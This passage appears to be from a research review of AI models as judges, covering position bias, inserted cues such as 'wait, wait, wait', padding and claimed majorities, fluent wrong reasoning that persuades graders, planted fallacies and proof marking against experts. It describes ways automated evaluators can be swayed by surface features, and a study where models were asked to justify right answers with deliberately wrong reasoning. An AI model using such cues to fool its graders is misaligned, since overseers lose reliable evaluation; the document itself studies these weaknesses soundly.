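To test for position bias, Wang and colleagues put the better answer first and then second. In the table, the number before the slash is the accuracy in per cent with the better answer first, and the number after it is the accuracy with the better answer second.

| Preference set | V3 | R1 | R1-70b | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed tasks (Emerton) | 39 / 93 | 60 / 85 | 61 / 72 | 84 / 70 |
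| Academic questions (Orca) | 59 / 91 | 71 / 82 | 73 / 68 | 73 / 69 |
| Python programs | 61 / 93 | 76 / 79 | 81 / 86 | 82 / 76 |
| Factual truthfulness (Truthy) | 59 / 79 | 73 / 78 | 62 / 71 | 69 / 76 |
| Average | 55 / 89 | 70 / 81 | 69 / 74 | 77 / 73 |

Wang and colleagues conclude from these numbers that reasoning models consistently favour the last answer. They suspect the cause is the training texts, in which a long stretch of reasoning usually comes before the conclusion. A model that has learned this pattern might treat the first answer as rough working and the second as the considered result.

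Wang and colleagues inserted the words "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers. Such phrases are common in the thinking of R1 and similar models, where they often come just before a correction. The insertion made the judges more likely to pick the second answer, although it gave no information about either one. They call this superficial reflection bias, and found it in V3 as well as in the two reasoning models.

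V3's results count against the idea that reasoning training creates this weakness. Across the four sets, V3 chose the second answer about 67% of the time, R1 about 56% and R1-70b about 53%, while GPT-4o chose the first slightly more often. If learning to reason taught a model to prefer the last answer, R1 should show a stronger preference than V3, but its excess over 50% is only about a third of V3's. Wang and colleagues acknowledge V3's similar pattern and attribute it to training data that DeepSeek's models share. That explanation is plausible, and it suggests that superficial reflection was a bias of DeepSeek's models in early 2025 that reasoning training weakened.

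The experiment also lacks a control phrase. A neutral interruption of the same length might have had some of the same effect, because these judges reacted to other stray text. In a distraction test, the researchers added a sentence such as "Answer B will go hiking this weekend". On the mixed-task set, V3 became less likely to choose the answer named in the sentence. Its accuracy fell from 70% to 40% when the sentence named the better answer and rose to 90% when it named the worse one. R1's accuracy shifted less, from 68% to 56% and 82% respectively. When the sentence named the better answer, the distilled R1-70b lost 4 points (78% to 74%), while Llama lost 20.

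The preference for the last answer also disappeared or reversed on the exam questions. On ten-option chemistry questions, V3 scored 57% when the right answer came first and 37% when it came last, while R1 scored 92% and 91%. The order of the options apparently has little effect on a model that can work out the answer, whichever position it tends to favor.

### One model with its thinking switched on and off

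Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, used Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, which can answer with or without a thinking phase. The models judged pairs of answers from RewardBench in both orders, with the same prompt in both modes. The researchers then tested the 4B model on a sample of 1,000 pairs with several cues: swapped answers, a claimed majority, a well-known name for one assistant, a note on an assistant's social identity, and an irrelevant sentence about volunteering at an animal shelter. In a separate test, another model padded the worse answer.

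Averaged over all six cues, the 4B judge kept about 91% of its verdicts with thinking and 85% without. Under padding, the figures were 83.5% and 73.9%. The benefit of thinking was uneven across question types, which these averages don't show. The next table gives the mean share of verdicts kept for the five cues other than padding, which the researchers tested only on hard chat and reasoning.

| RewardBench category | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking on | Verdicts kept, off | Verdicts kept, on |
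|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 95.1% | 95.3% |
| Hard chat | 60.1% | 78.8% | 80.2% | 85.0% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% | 92.0% | 94.1% |
| Reasoning | 77.1% | 96.1% | 83.2% | 96.1% |

In the reasoning category, which consists of mathematics and code, thinking made the judge far more accurate and consistent. It changed little in ordinary chat, partly because the 4B judge was already right 95% of the time. In hard chat, where the differences are subtle and style can compete with correctness, accuracy rose by 19 points but the share of verdicts that stayed the same rose by only 5. Under one cue, the well-known name, the thinking judge was less consistent on hard chat than the non-thinking one (83.7% against 85.7%), although Jayarao and colleagues describe the gain on hard chat as general.

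The study sent each original prompt only once, so the figures mix the effect of each cue with random changes in verdicts. The irrelevant sentence is a rough substitute for a repeat because it gives the judge no reason to prefer either answer. It changed 10.8 verdicts per 100 without thinking and 6.2 with thinking, a drop of 4.6 points that accounts for most of the average gain of about 6. This suggests that thinking mainly makes verdicts steadier in general. The claimed majority changed 2.6 more verdicts per 100 than the irrelevant sentence without thinking and 2.0 more with thinking, so thinking barely reduced its additional effect.

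On hard chat, padding changed 40.6% of verdicts without thinking, 25 percentage points more than the irrelevant sentence did. With thinking, it changed 28.1%, which was 17 points more than the irrelevant sentence. Thinking cut the extra effect by about 30%, but padding still affected the judge more than any other cue. The comparison is rough because the padding test used only questions with checkable answers, so it may have covered different pairs. The test also padded only the worse answer, so it could not detect a penalty for padding.

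Very small judges gained less from thinking. The 0.6B model improved from 64% to 83% on ordinary chat and from 52% to 70% on reasoning, but it only went from 45% to 47% on hard chat and stayed at 48% on safety, both below chance. Jayarao and colleagues ran the cue tests only on the 4B model, so their study can't show whether the gain in robustness grows or shrinks with model size.

Subramanian made the same kind of comparison in November 2026 with newer and stronger judges. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 judged with reasoning off and at a medium setting, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B judged with thinking off and on. The table gives their accuracy. In the first two benchmarks, the judge picks the better of two answers, and in RewardBench 2 it picks the best of four. In PPE, it scores sixteen answers to one question, and accuracy is how often the answer it scores highest is correct.

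| Benchmark | GPT-5.6, off | GPT-5.6, on | Qwen3.5-4B, off | Qwen3.5-4B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench (correctness) | 84.4% | 93.1% | 65.6% | 84.0% |
| LLMBar (following instructions) | 87.8% | 89.6% | 67.3% | 84.7% |
| RewardBench 2 (mixed requests) | 82.7% | 87.8% | 72.3% | 85.0% |
| PPE (questions with one right answer) | 74.4% | 91.2% | not tested | not tested |

GPT-5.6 gained most from reasoning on benchmarks where each question has a checkable answer, and least on LLMBar, which tests whether an answer did what the user requested. On JudgeBench, reasoning removed more than half of GPT-5.6's errors. The Qwen model, which has 4 billion parameters, gained 13 to 18 points on all three of its benchmarks. With reasoning, it did as well on JudgeBench as the much more expensive GPT-5.6 did without it.

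The Qwen result has some limitations. Subramanian ran the thinking version in only one answer order, while the other figures average both orders. Thinking was limited to 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and the judge had to be forced to a verdict at that limit in 26% to 63% of cases, depending on the benchmark. It also took a median of 117 seconds per judgment on a laptop. These limitations are unlikely to have inflated the gain, since averaging two orders usually helps a judge and cutting its thinking short should hurt it.

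When the order of the answers was swapped on JudgeBench, GPT-5.6 without reasoning changed 9.7% of its verdicts, while the two judges that reasoned changed 1.4% to 2.6%. This is the cleanest evidence that reasoning reduces position bias in judging, because for GPT-5.6 only the reasoning setting changed.

### How long a model thinks

Jayarao and colleagues and Subramanian each compared thinking with no thinking, so their results don't show how a judge's bias changes with the length of its thinking. Three studies of other tasks offer evidence on this, but their findings conflict.

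*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much the order of material in the prompt affects question answering. Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step consistently reduced the effect, and models with a thinking mode, such as DeepSeek-V3.2, showed almost none of it. This fits with the audit by Norman and colleagues, who switched off or minimised reasoning in most of their judges and measured twice as much position bias in DeepSeek-V3.2 as in GPT-4o. The two studies used different tasks, but thinking mode may largely remove the bias that the audit found in DeepSeek-V3.2.

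*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found the opposite in four small models choosing between economic options. Asking them to explain their reasoning before choosing raised the estimated position bias from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.38 to 1.52 for Ministral 3 8B and from 0.72 to 2.13 for Gemma 2 9B. For Qwen3 8B, the bias went from 0.31 to −1.14, which means it switched to favouring the other position. If these estimates are on the usual logistic scale, a model choosing between two equally attractive options would pick the favoured position 54% of the time with a bias of 0.17 and 93% of the time with a bias of 2.63.

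The study suggests that written reasoning may justify a preference for a position instead of correcting it. Reasoning also made the models' choices more deterministic in general, so some of the increase may be an existing bias that random variation used to hide. The type of question probably matters most. Reasoning can reach the right answer to a factual question from any starting point, but a choice that depends on someone's taste for risk has no right answer, so a model can reason its way to whichever option it happens to discuss first. Much the same applies when a judge compares two equally good travel blog posts.

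Of the three studies, only *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) varied the length of thinking. It paired reasoning models from four families with matched models that don't reason, and set thinking limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. The models responded to 30 short decision stories built around six human biases. Only anchoring, the pull of a number mentioned earlier, went in the direction typical of people, with a large effect (1.89 standard deviations). Raising the thinking limit did not reduce it. A one-line instruction to restate the earlier number before answering reduced it on all five anchoring stories, but five are too few for a firm result (p = 0.057).

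Kraishan set ceilings on thinking length, but a model may stop well before it reaches one, so a higher ceiling doesn't guarantee longer thought. The study also covers anchoring, not answer order. Even so, it doesn't support the idea that a judge will lose a bias if it thinks for long enough. The gains in judging were measured against no thinking at all, and Qwen3.5-4B got most of the way to GPT-5.6's best JudgeBench score even though its thinking was often cut short.

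### What the judge can work out for itself

These results suggest that reasoning helps a judge when it can work out the answer and helps little when it can't. Another of Subramanian's experiments tests this almost directly by giving the answer to judges that do no reasoning. The study's 14 decision models scored 66.6% to 84.6% on JudgeBench when they compared the two answers unaided. When GPT-5.6 wrote a short reference answer for each question and the decision models only had to check which answer agreed with it, 11 of the 14 scored 90.3% to 93.4%. GPT-5.6 scored 93.1% when it reasoned and judged the pairs itself. Most of the benefit of reasoning on JudgeBench therefore comes from working out the solution, which another model could supply just as well.

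Reference answers worked badly for requests with no single right answer. On RewardBench 2, which includes many such requests, 11 of the 14 decision models did worse with a reference than with a checklist of criteria. On RM-Bench, the reference removed the penalty for a plain right answer, because a judge that only has to compare final answers can ignore presentation. When the wrong answer was the more elaborate one, the decision model Jev 1.14 lost 12.9 points of accuracy without a reference and 0.1 with one.

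An analysis by Jayarao and colleagues suggests a broader version of the idea, that for thinking to help, the judge needs something to check but doesn't have to be able to solve the problem. They counted the pairs that the 4B judge got right with thinking and wrong without it, or the reverse. Thinking corrected about 90% of the non-thinking judge's errors in the reasoning category, 57% in hard chat and 39% in safety. It also introduced some new errors, but far fewer. In hard chat, for example, it corrected 22.5 errors per 100 pairs and introduced 4. Hard chat seldom calls for a calculation, but thinking lets the judge reread the request and check whether each answer meets it.

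Safety, which had the lowest share of corrected errors, fits this version. Whether a refusal is right depends on which requests the developer wants refused, which a judge can't deduce from the answers. A written rubric raised the 4B model's accuracy on safety from 84.2% to 95.3%, while thinking raised it only to 87.7%. For the 1.7B model, a rubric added 13 points and thinking added nothing.

The results for claimed majorities on preference pairs are harder to fit with those above. R1 and V3 were about equally accurate without the cue (70% and 71%), but the cue lowered R1's accuracy by 20 points and V3's by 32. In the formula $s = aq + bc$ for a judge's opinion, reasoning training seems to have lowered $b$, the pull of the cue, without raising $a$, the judge's grasp of quality. But R1 and V3 also differ in other parts of their training, and GPT-4o lost only 7 points without any reasoning training.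 Qwen3 4B has the same parameters with and without thinking, and thinking hardly reduced how much more a claimed majority affected it than an irrelevant sentence did.

A judge that can check an answer may still not rely on its check. R1 solved 91% of the chemistry questions but still lost 13 points when an option was attributed to an imaginary professor. In one history example, R1 found evidence against the professor's option in its written reasoning, then chose that option anyway.

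If the hypothesis is right, reasoning should help least against cues that leave nothing to verify, such as tone and layout. The evidence is thin but points that way. Citations and emotional rewrites still changed many of Claude Opus 5.5's verdicts when it used thinking. In Soumik's markdown test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had trained to think before answering, showed the strongest preference and GPT-4o the weakest, but these models come from different companies and differ in far more than reasoning. Subramanian reports no RM-Bench results for the thinking judges, so GPT-5.6 has not been tested with reasoning on the elaborate wrong answers that lowered its score by 11 points without it.

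## Wrong answers accompanied by fluent reasoning

A developer can show a judge the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. This reasoning gives the judge something to check, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tests which effect is larger by having ten judges mark the same answers with and without the reasoning.

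### The same answers, marked twice

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B answered 500 questions from each of four datasets. Natural Questions covers single facts, HotpotQA requires combining several facts, GSM8K has school-level word problems, and MATH500 has competition problems. The judges had no reference answer. They had to reply with only "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, so they could not reason in writing first. "Uncertain" counted as a rejection, even when the judge could not tell whether the answer was correct.

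The study defines its "overconfidence" figure as the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, but the published numbers are shares of all answers. One judge is enough to show this. On Natural Questions, 23.2% of the answers were right. When Qwen3-8B judged them without the reasoning, it accepted 57.8% of all answers, and the right answers it rejected made up 3.6% of the total. It therefore accepted 23.2 − 3.6 = 19.6 right answers per 100, which leaves 57.8 − 19.6 = 38.2 wrong ones, exactly the published overconfidence. Dividing by the 76.8% of answers that were wrong gives the false acceptance rate:

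$$\frac{38.2}{76.8} \approx 50\% \text{ without the reasoning}, \qquad \frac{65.8}{76.8} \approx 86\% \text{ with it}$$

The table applies the same correction to all ten judges and adds the share of right answers that each one accepted.

| Judge (Natural Questions) | Wrong answers accepted: answer only | Wrong answers accepted: with reasoning | Right answers accepted: answer only | Right answers accepted: with reasoning |
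|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58% | 74% | 94% | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 84% | 96% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50% | 81% | 84% | 94% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75% | 80% | 95% | 94% |
| GLM4-32B | 61% | 83% | 97% | 99% |
| GLM4-Z1-32B | 19% | 57% | 75% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 89% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 91% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 91% | 56% |

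Seven judges accepted more wrong answers once they saw the reasoning. The other three, which Tu and colleagues class as strong based on their size and question-answering accuracy, accepted fewer or about as many. On HotpotQA, the false acceptance rate rose from 46% to 73% for Qwen3-8B and fell from 16% to 7% for DeepSeek-V3.1. The published HotpotQA figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly repeat those of Llama 3.1 8B, so they are unusable.

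Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can use reasoning as evidence, but the last two columns make the improvement look smaller. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected many more wrong answers after it saw the reasoning, but it also rejected 44% of the right ones, up from 9%. The gap between its acceptance rates for right and wrong answers narrowed from 62 points to 48. DeepSeek-V3.1's gap widened a little, from 46 points to 52. Both judges mainly became stricter, which raises accuracy on a dataset where three quarters of the answers are wrong. A judge that always said "uncertain" would have been correct 76.8% of the time, slightly more often than DeepSeek-V3.1 with the reasoning (76.2%), though less often than Claude (84.0%).

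One likely reason judges reject right answers is that the reasoning behind them can contain mistakes. Developers usually train reasoning models on whether the final answer is right, as Tu and colleagues point out, so the training doesn't require every step to be sound. A strict judge that finds a faulty step may then reject a correct answer, even though the prompt asked only about the answer.

Size helped the Llama judges but barely helped the Qwen3 judges. When the judges could see the reasoning, the larger Llama accepted 74% of the wrong answers and the smaller one accepted 92%. The three Qwen3 judges, which range from 8 to 32 billion parameters, accepted 86%, 81% and 80%, from smallest to largest.

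### A judge trained to reason

GLM4-32B and GLM4-Z1-32B, both from Zhipu AI, are the closest the study has to a matched pair, and only the second is reasoning-trained. When shown the answer alone, GLM4-Z1-32B accepted 19% of wrong answers and GLM4-32B accepted 61%. When the reasoning was included, those rates rose to 57% and 83%. The reasoning-trained model accepted fewer wrong answers in both cases, but including the reasoning increased its odds of accepting one by a factor of 5.6, compared with 3.1 for GLM4-32B.

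The Z1 model's low starting rate seems to come partly from a general tendency to answer "certain" less often. On GSM8K, where 94% of the answers were right, it accepted only 43% of the right answers when they were shown without the reasoning, while GLM4-32B accepted 92%. The study also required an immediate verdict, so it measured the habits left by reasoning training, not how well such a judge does when it can reason first. A judge that worked out its own answer first might well resist wrong answers better, as R1 did when an imaginary professor endorsed a wrong option in mathematics.

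### Mathematics

GSM8K is a weak test of false acceptance, because only 30 of the 500 answers were wrong. Qwen3-8B's agreement with the truth rose from 75% to 95% when it saw the reasoning, but it also accepted 99% of the answers, so the increase doesn't show that it got better at spotting wrong ones.

MATH500 is more informative, because Tu and colleagues built a balanced subset with 70 right and 70 wrong answers. Of the 70 wrong ones, Qwen3-8B accepted 37 without the reasoning and 59 with it, and Qwen3-14B went from 24 to 61. The strong judges no longer behaved alike. When the reasoning was added, GPT-4o went from accepting 1 to 6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 49 to 38, and DeepSeek-V3.1 from 58 to 61. A judge that is hard to fool about facts may still accept wrong mathematics, at least when it has no room to do the calculation.

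### When a better model writes the reasoning

All the figures so far come from reasoning by an 8-billion-parameter model, but Tu and colleagues also had larger models write the answers. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o's false acceptance rate was about the same with Qwen3-8B's reasoning (29%) as without it (30%). Including the reasoning raised the rate from 29% to 37% for Qwen3-14B's answers, from 32% to 38% for Qwen3-32B's, and from 17% to 87% for DeepSeek-V3.1's. Six judges marked the DeepSeek answers, of which 46.4% were right, so their false acceptance rates are calculated over the 53.6% that were wrong.

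| Judge (answers and reasoning by DeepSeek-V3.1) | Wrong answers accepted: answer only | Wrong answers accepted: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B | 23% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% | 63% |

Every judge accepted far more wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the weaker author's reasoning had made stricter, accepted five times as many as before, while its acceptance of right answers fell from 92% to 78%. It could barely tell right answers from wrong ones when shown the reasoning. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning looks plausible and well structured even when it is wrong.

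The author's strength is probably part of the explanation, but DeepSeek's answers seem to differ in other ways too. When the judges saw only the answers, they rejected DeepSeek's wrong ones much more readily than Qwen3-8B's, which is not what one would expect from a better author. GPT-4o also rejected 34% of DeepSeek's right answers on GSM8K, compared with 6% of Qwen3-8B's right answers, when it saw no reasoning. Perhaps DeepSeek's final answers were barer and gave the judge less information. The reasoning still clearly did damage, because the judges marked the same answers with and without it. It is less certain that the author's strength explains why DeepSeek's reasoning did so much more damage.

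If the cause is the strength of the model that wrote the reasoning, better judges won't remove this weakness by themselves, because the models they grade are also improving. Developers often use a judge on models of similar ability, and the figure for DeepSeek-V3.1 judging its own reasoning rose from 18% to 94%.

A model need not favor its own work to produce such a result. In a separate sample, Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of its answers when it judged them immediately after writing them, 61.7% when it saw the answers and reasoning as an outside judge, and 53.7% when it saw the answers alone.

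### An early mistake and a coherent sequel

Tu and colleagues think that reasoning misleads weak judges because it can stay coherent after an early error. When asked who the girl is in the video for Green Day's song "21 Guns", Qwen3-8B first places the song on the wrong album, *American Idiot* instead of *21st Century Breakdown*. It then builds a consistent story about a fan who took part in the video and names the wrong woman. Each step follows reasonably from the last, so a judge can't find the error by checking whether the steps fit together. It would have to know the correct album or woman.

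Stronger judges know more facts and can sometimes use a clue in the reasoning to spot a wrong answer. When asked in which year Toyota first came to the United States, Qwen3-8B answered 1958. In its reasoning, it mentioned that some sources give 1957, the correct year, but dismissed that date. Strong judges rejected its answer.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't test it. The reasoning also repeats its conclusion several times, includes claims that the answer was checked, and lengthens the text, and any of these might sway a judge. A proper test would insert a false premise early in a sound chain of reasoning, let the rest follow from it, and compare the result with a chain whose error comes last.

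Tu and colleagues ran a different controlled test on a new sample of Qwen3-8B's answers to Natural Questions, of which 44.8% were right. They inserted four true but irrelevant sentences into the reasoning, such as the statement that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. They then made some of these sentences false, for instance by changing 365 days to 100. The table gives the share of all answers, right or wrong, that each judge accepted.

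| Judge | Answer only | With reasoning | Irrelevant facts at the start | Irrelevant facts at the end | One of the starting facts made false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 97% | 93% | 95% | 95% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 91% | 61% | 86% | 59% |
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 87% | 58% | 82% | 55% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79% | 85% | 75% | 89% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 49% | 18% | 39% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 24% | 1% | 2% | 1% |

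Every judge accepted fewer answers when irrelevant facts were inserted at the start, though Llama 3.1 8B's acceptance rate barely changed. Tu and colleagues take this as a sign that fluent reasoning persuades judges. The inserted facts also acted as a surface cue, since they had no bearing on the answer, and the two strongest judges in the test reacted to them most. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted 1% of the answers although 44.8% were right, so it rejected nearly all the right ones. GPT-4o accepted 18%, so it rejected at least 59% of the right ones. The 2026 judges in the rerun of CALM similarly penalized padding and invented citations.

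Making one of the inserted facts false changed acceptance by at most 5 more points for any judge. Adding more false facts lowered acceptance further for some judges, but in no steady pattern. The paper also seems to have swapped two labels, since in the printed prompts the version labelled as entirely false contains three false statements and the version labelled as having three contains four. Correcting the labels does not produce a steady trend either. The judges evidently responded more to the presence of inserted material than to whether it was true.

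The same facts lowered Qwen3-8B's acceptance by 30 points when they came at the start of the reasoning and by 5 points when they came at the end. Tu and colleagues compare this to a human reader who distrusts a whole argument after an early slip. The early errors that they say go unnoticed are of a different kind. A wrong album title blends into a discussion of Green Day, and the rest of the reasoning depends on it, while a sentence about the Earth's orbit stands out.

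### Planted fallacies next to a sound answer

Judges seem far better at spotting bad reasoning in CALM's fallacy test. Both answers in a pair reach the right result, but GPT-4-Turbo has made the reasoning in the originally better one faulty. In Ye and colleagues' example, the flawed answer argues that 3.8 is larger than 3.11 because it has fewer digits. The judge should now prefer the other answer, even though it is less clearly written.

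In Subramanian's November 2026 study, Claude Haiku 5.5 moved away from the flawed answer in 97% of the pairs and Claude Opus 5.5, with thinking, in 93%. GPT-5.6 did so in 89% without reasoning and 90% with it. With 150 pairs, a gap of a few points between judges could be chance, but the results give no sign that a larger or a reasoning judge does better. Some of the remaining misses may not be mistakes, because a judge has no reason to switch if the rewrite left the reasoning intact. The two models that audited the rewrites for Subramanian rejected at most 17% of the fallacy set.

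Results from 2024 are hard to compare because Ye and colleagues scored this test with the robustness rate, which counts unchanged verdicts as successes, although in this test an unchanged verdict is a failure. Taken literally, their score of 98% for GPT-4o would mean that it overlooked almost every fallacy. The score must be the share of fallacies GPT-4o caught, since the same model overlooked only about 1 in 100 beyond chance when Lukassen and colleagues reran the test. On that reading, judges had little room to improve after 2024, and the 2026 judges in the rerun did no better than GPT-4o.

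### Right answers for wrong reasons

Flawed reasoning is harder to recognise when there is no sound answer to compare it with. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to answer benchmark questions correctly but to justify each answer with a wrong explanation, presented as if it were right. The prompt gave the example that 2 + 2 is 4 because adding two and two gives five. Each model then received its own text in a new prompt and had to judge whether the answer was correct but the reasoning incorrect or misleading.

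Mancoridis and Hitzig tested whether models recognised their own flawed explanations, and report agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is guessing and 1 is recognising every one. The average was 0.58, or 79% recognised. GPT-4o scored 1.00, Gemini 3 Pro 0.90, Claude Opus 4.5 0.33 (about 67%) and GPT-5 −0.05. When models had to write and then recognise a correct answer with an incomplete justification, the average was −0.08, no better than guessing.

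These scores measure a model's consistency with itself, and a low one has two possible causes. GPT-5 may have failed to detect the flaw it planted, or it may never have planted one, in which case "no" was the correct answer. Training models to give accurate explanations may make them worse at producing flawed ones. GPT-4o's perfect score is no better evidence of skill, because its errors may have been cruder, and a model that always answered "yes" would also have scored 1.00. The standard errors imply only about 20 to 40 explanations per model, so Opus 4.5's score could lie anywhere from slightly below chance to about 0.75.

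Mancoridis and Hitzig found that self-agreement is a poor guide to reliability. Models whose answers were more consistent across the twelve tests also repeated more of the medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. This link held between models but not within a single model, so self-agreement can't predict which topics a given model will get wrong.

### Why comparing is easier than marking

Ye and colleagues chose pairwise comparison for most of CALM because a judge without a reference answer has trouble scoring objectively and is easily swayed by context. A simple model shows how much the format alone can matter. Suppose the judge's impression of each answer is a number that averages $d$ higher for sound answers than for flawed ones, with a random error of standard deviation 1. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$.

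A judge that marks one answer at a time needs a threshold. If it places the threshold exactly halfway between the two averages, it is right with probability $\Phi(d/2)$. A judge that sees one sound and one flawed answer only has to pick the better impression. If a share $\rho$ of the error's variance is common to both answers, that part cancels out, and the judge is right with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}\right)$$

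With $d = 1.5$, the judge is right 77% of the time when it marks answers one at a time. When it compares two answers, it is right 86% of the time if its errors on them are independent and 93% if half the error variance is shared. Shared errors are likely because both answers address the same question. A judge that knows little about the subject, or tends to trust any fluent reasoning, overrates both answers by a similar amount.

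The 77% is also a best case because it assumes an ideal threshold. Fluent reasoning raises the ratings a judge gives to both right and wrong answers, so a threshold that suited bare answers becomes far too low. Qwen3-8B accepted 86% of the wrong answers and 96% of the right ones, which is consistent with this. Comparing answers with each other avoids the problem because it requires no threshold.

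The model leaves out another advantage of comparing two solutions to the same problem. The judge knows to examine the step where they diverge, and the correct solution shows what that step should have been. A judge that sees only the flawed solution must check every step and supply the missing knowledge itself.

Subramanian found that Kev-4B, a small decision model, detected 97% of the planted fallacies when it compared the two answers side by side. It detected 74% when it scored each answer in a separate request and the higher score decided the verdict, and 69% when it also used a checklist of criteria. None of the three methods used a threshold, so the loss comes from scoring the answers separately. The same difficulty may help explain why the best judges in *Time to REFLECT*, which also scored clean and flawed versions separately, caught only about half of the planted flaws.

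Rates of 90% and above are therefore weak evidence about a judge that marks single answers, as the judges of Tu and colleagues did. The planted fallacies are probably also easier to see than the mistakes models make unprompted, for instance in proofs. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the fallacies to be wrong, whereas a model that errs usually builds the rest of its argument around the error. A comparison only helps if one of the answers is sound. When two attempts start from the same false premise, comparing them does not expose it, and the judge has to choose between them on how well they are written.

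## Judges' marks compared with experts' marks on proofs

Unlike CALM's planted fallacies, the mistakes in proofs written by models occur naturally. They are hard to spot because one false step can invalidate an argument that is otherwise sound. In *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026) describe a proof in which Gemini 2.5 Flash falsely asserted that two probability measures are equivalent, called this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory", and reasoned correctly from there to the wrong conclusion. Nothing in the style of the proof reveals the error.

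Experts mostly agree on whether a proof works, so their marks give researchers a firm standard for testing a language-model judge. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had 41% of a set of proofs marked by more than one expert, on a scale of 0 to 7. The experts' marks were within one point of each other in 87.5% of cases.

### University proofs

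For *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) collected 272 late undergraduate and early graduate problems in ten fields and had five models solve each one. Forty-eight experts spent over 1,000 hours marking the roughly 1,300 proofs on a six-step scale from 0 to 1. Two experts marked each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. Seven judges then marked the same proofs using a rubric that the experts had revised.

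A mark of 0.9 or more counts as a pass, and the experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. The table compares three judges with the experts. Gonzalez and colleagues report all the false acceptance rates. The last column and the shares of sound proofs rejected by GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick are calculated from the pass rates.

| Judge | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Sound proofs rejected | Same verdict as experts |
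|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% | 74% |

GPT-5.2 Pro passed fewer flawed proofs and failed fewer sound ones than DeepSeek-V3, but it still passed more than a third of the flawed proofs. Gonzalez and colleagues call DeepSeek-V3 the best aligned because its pass rate is closest to the experts', but its two kinds of error partly cancel out in that rate. A judge that passed every proof would have matched the experts 68% of the time.

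Whether judges marked higher or lower than the experts varied by field. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick marked 0.36 higher on average and Qwen 2.5 Max 0.30 higher. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 marked 0.14 lower and Grok 4 marked 0.15 lower. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that judges reward rigorous-looking arguments in discrete mathematics and penalise routine contour integration steps that experts accept.

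Part of this pattern may come from the quality of the proofs. The solvers did very well in calculation-heavy fields and badly in combinatorics, where the experts passed only 27.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's proofs. Let $p$ be the share of sound proofs in a field, $L$ the share of flawed proofs that a judge passes and $H$ the share of sound ones that it rejects. The judge's pass rate then differs from the experts' by

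$$(1-p)L - pH$$

A judge with DeepSeek-V3's overall rates would pass too many proofs by 19 percentage points where 40% are sound, and too few by 10 points where 95% are. It would therefore look lenient in one field and harsh in another, even though its rates were the same in both.

Gonzalez and colleagues also tested whether formatting influenced the marks. Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick tended to give slightly higher marks to proofs with denser LaTeX, the code that typesets formulas (correlations of 0.169 and 0.157), but GPT-5.2 Pro did not. LaTeX density explains less than 3% of the variation in either judge's marks, and dense formulas may sometimes accompany better proofs. Still, the results are consistent with the strongest judge relying less on how a proof looks.

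Experts often deducted marks for missing conditions. In one algorithms problem, solvers assumed without justification that a graph was finite, which made their induction terminate. In a graph theory problem, they assumed the one-to-one correspondence they had to verify and ignored the requirement that the graph be connected. Experts routinely took off 0.5 to 0.75 for assuming finiteness or skipping a core derivation, whereas the judges often gave credit for persuasive structure.

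GPT-5.2 Pro's marks had a correlation of 0.69 with the experts' and differed from them by 0.13 on average. With a stricter rubric, which penalised using advanced theorems without deriving them, the figures were 0.67 and 0.14. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that the judge largely ignores the rubric. The test is imperfect because the experts had not used the stricter rubric, so a judge that followed it could have agreed with them less.

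### Olympiad proofs

Ma and colleagues tested judges on 145 problems from six mathematics competitions. OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 wrote 435 solutions, and experts marked them using a marking scheme for each problem. The judges marked the same solutions under several conditions, two of which appear in the table. In the first, the judge was given only the problem and the proof. In the second, it also had a reference solution and the experts' marking scheme. The table gives each judge's bias in both conditions, which is the average amount by which its marks exceeded the experts'. The last column gives the average size of the error in the second condition, whether the mark was too high or too low.

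| Judge | Bias without help | Bias with reference and scheme | Average error with reference and scheme |
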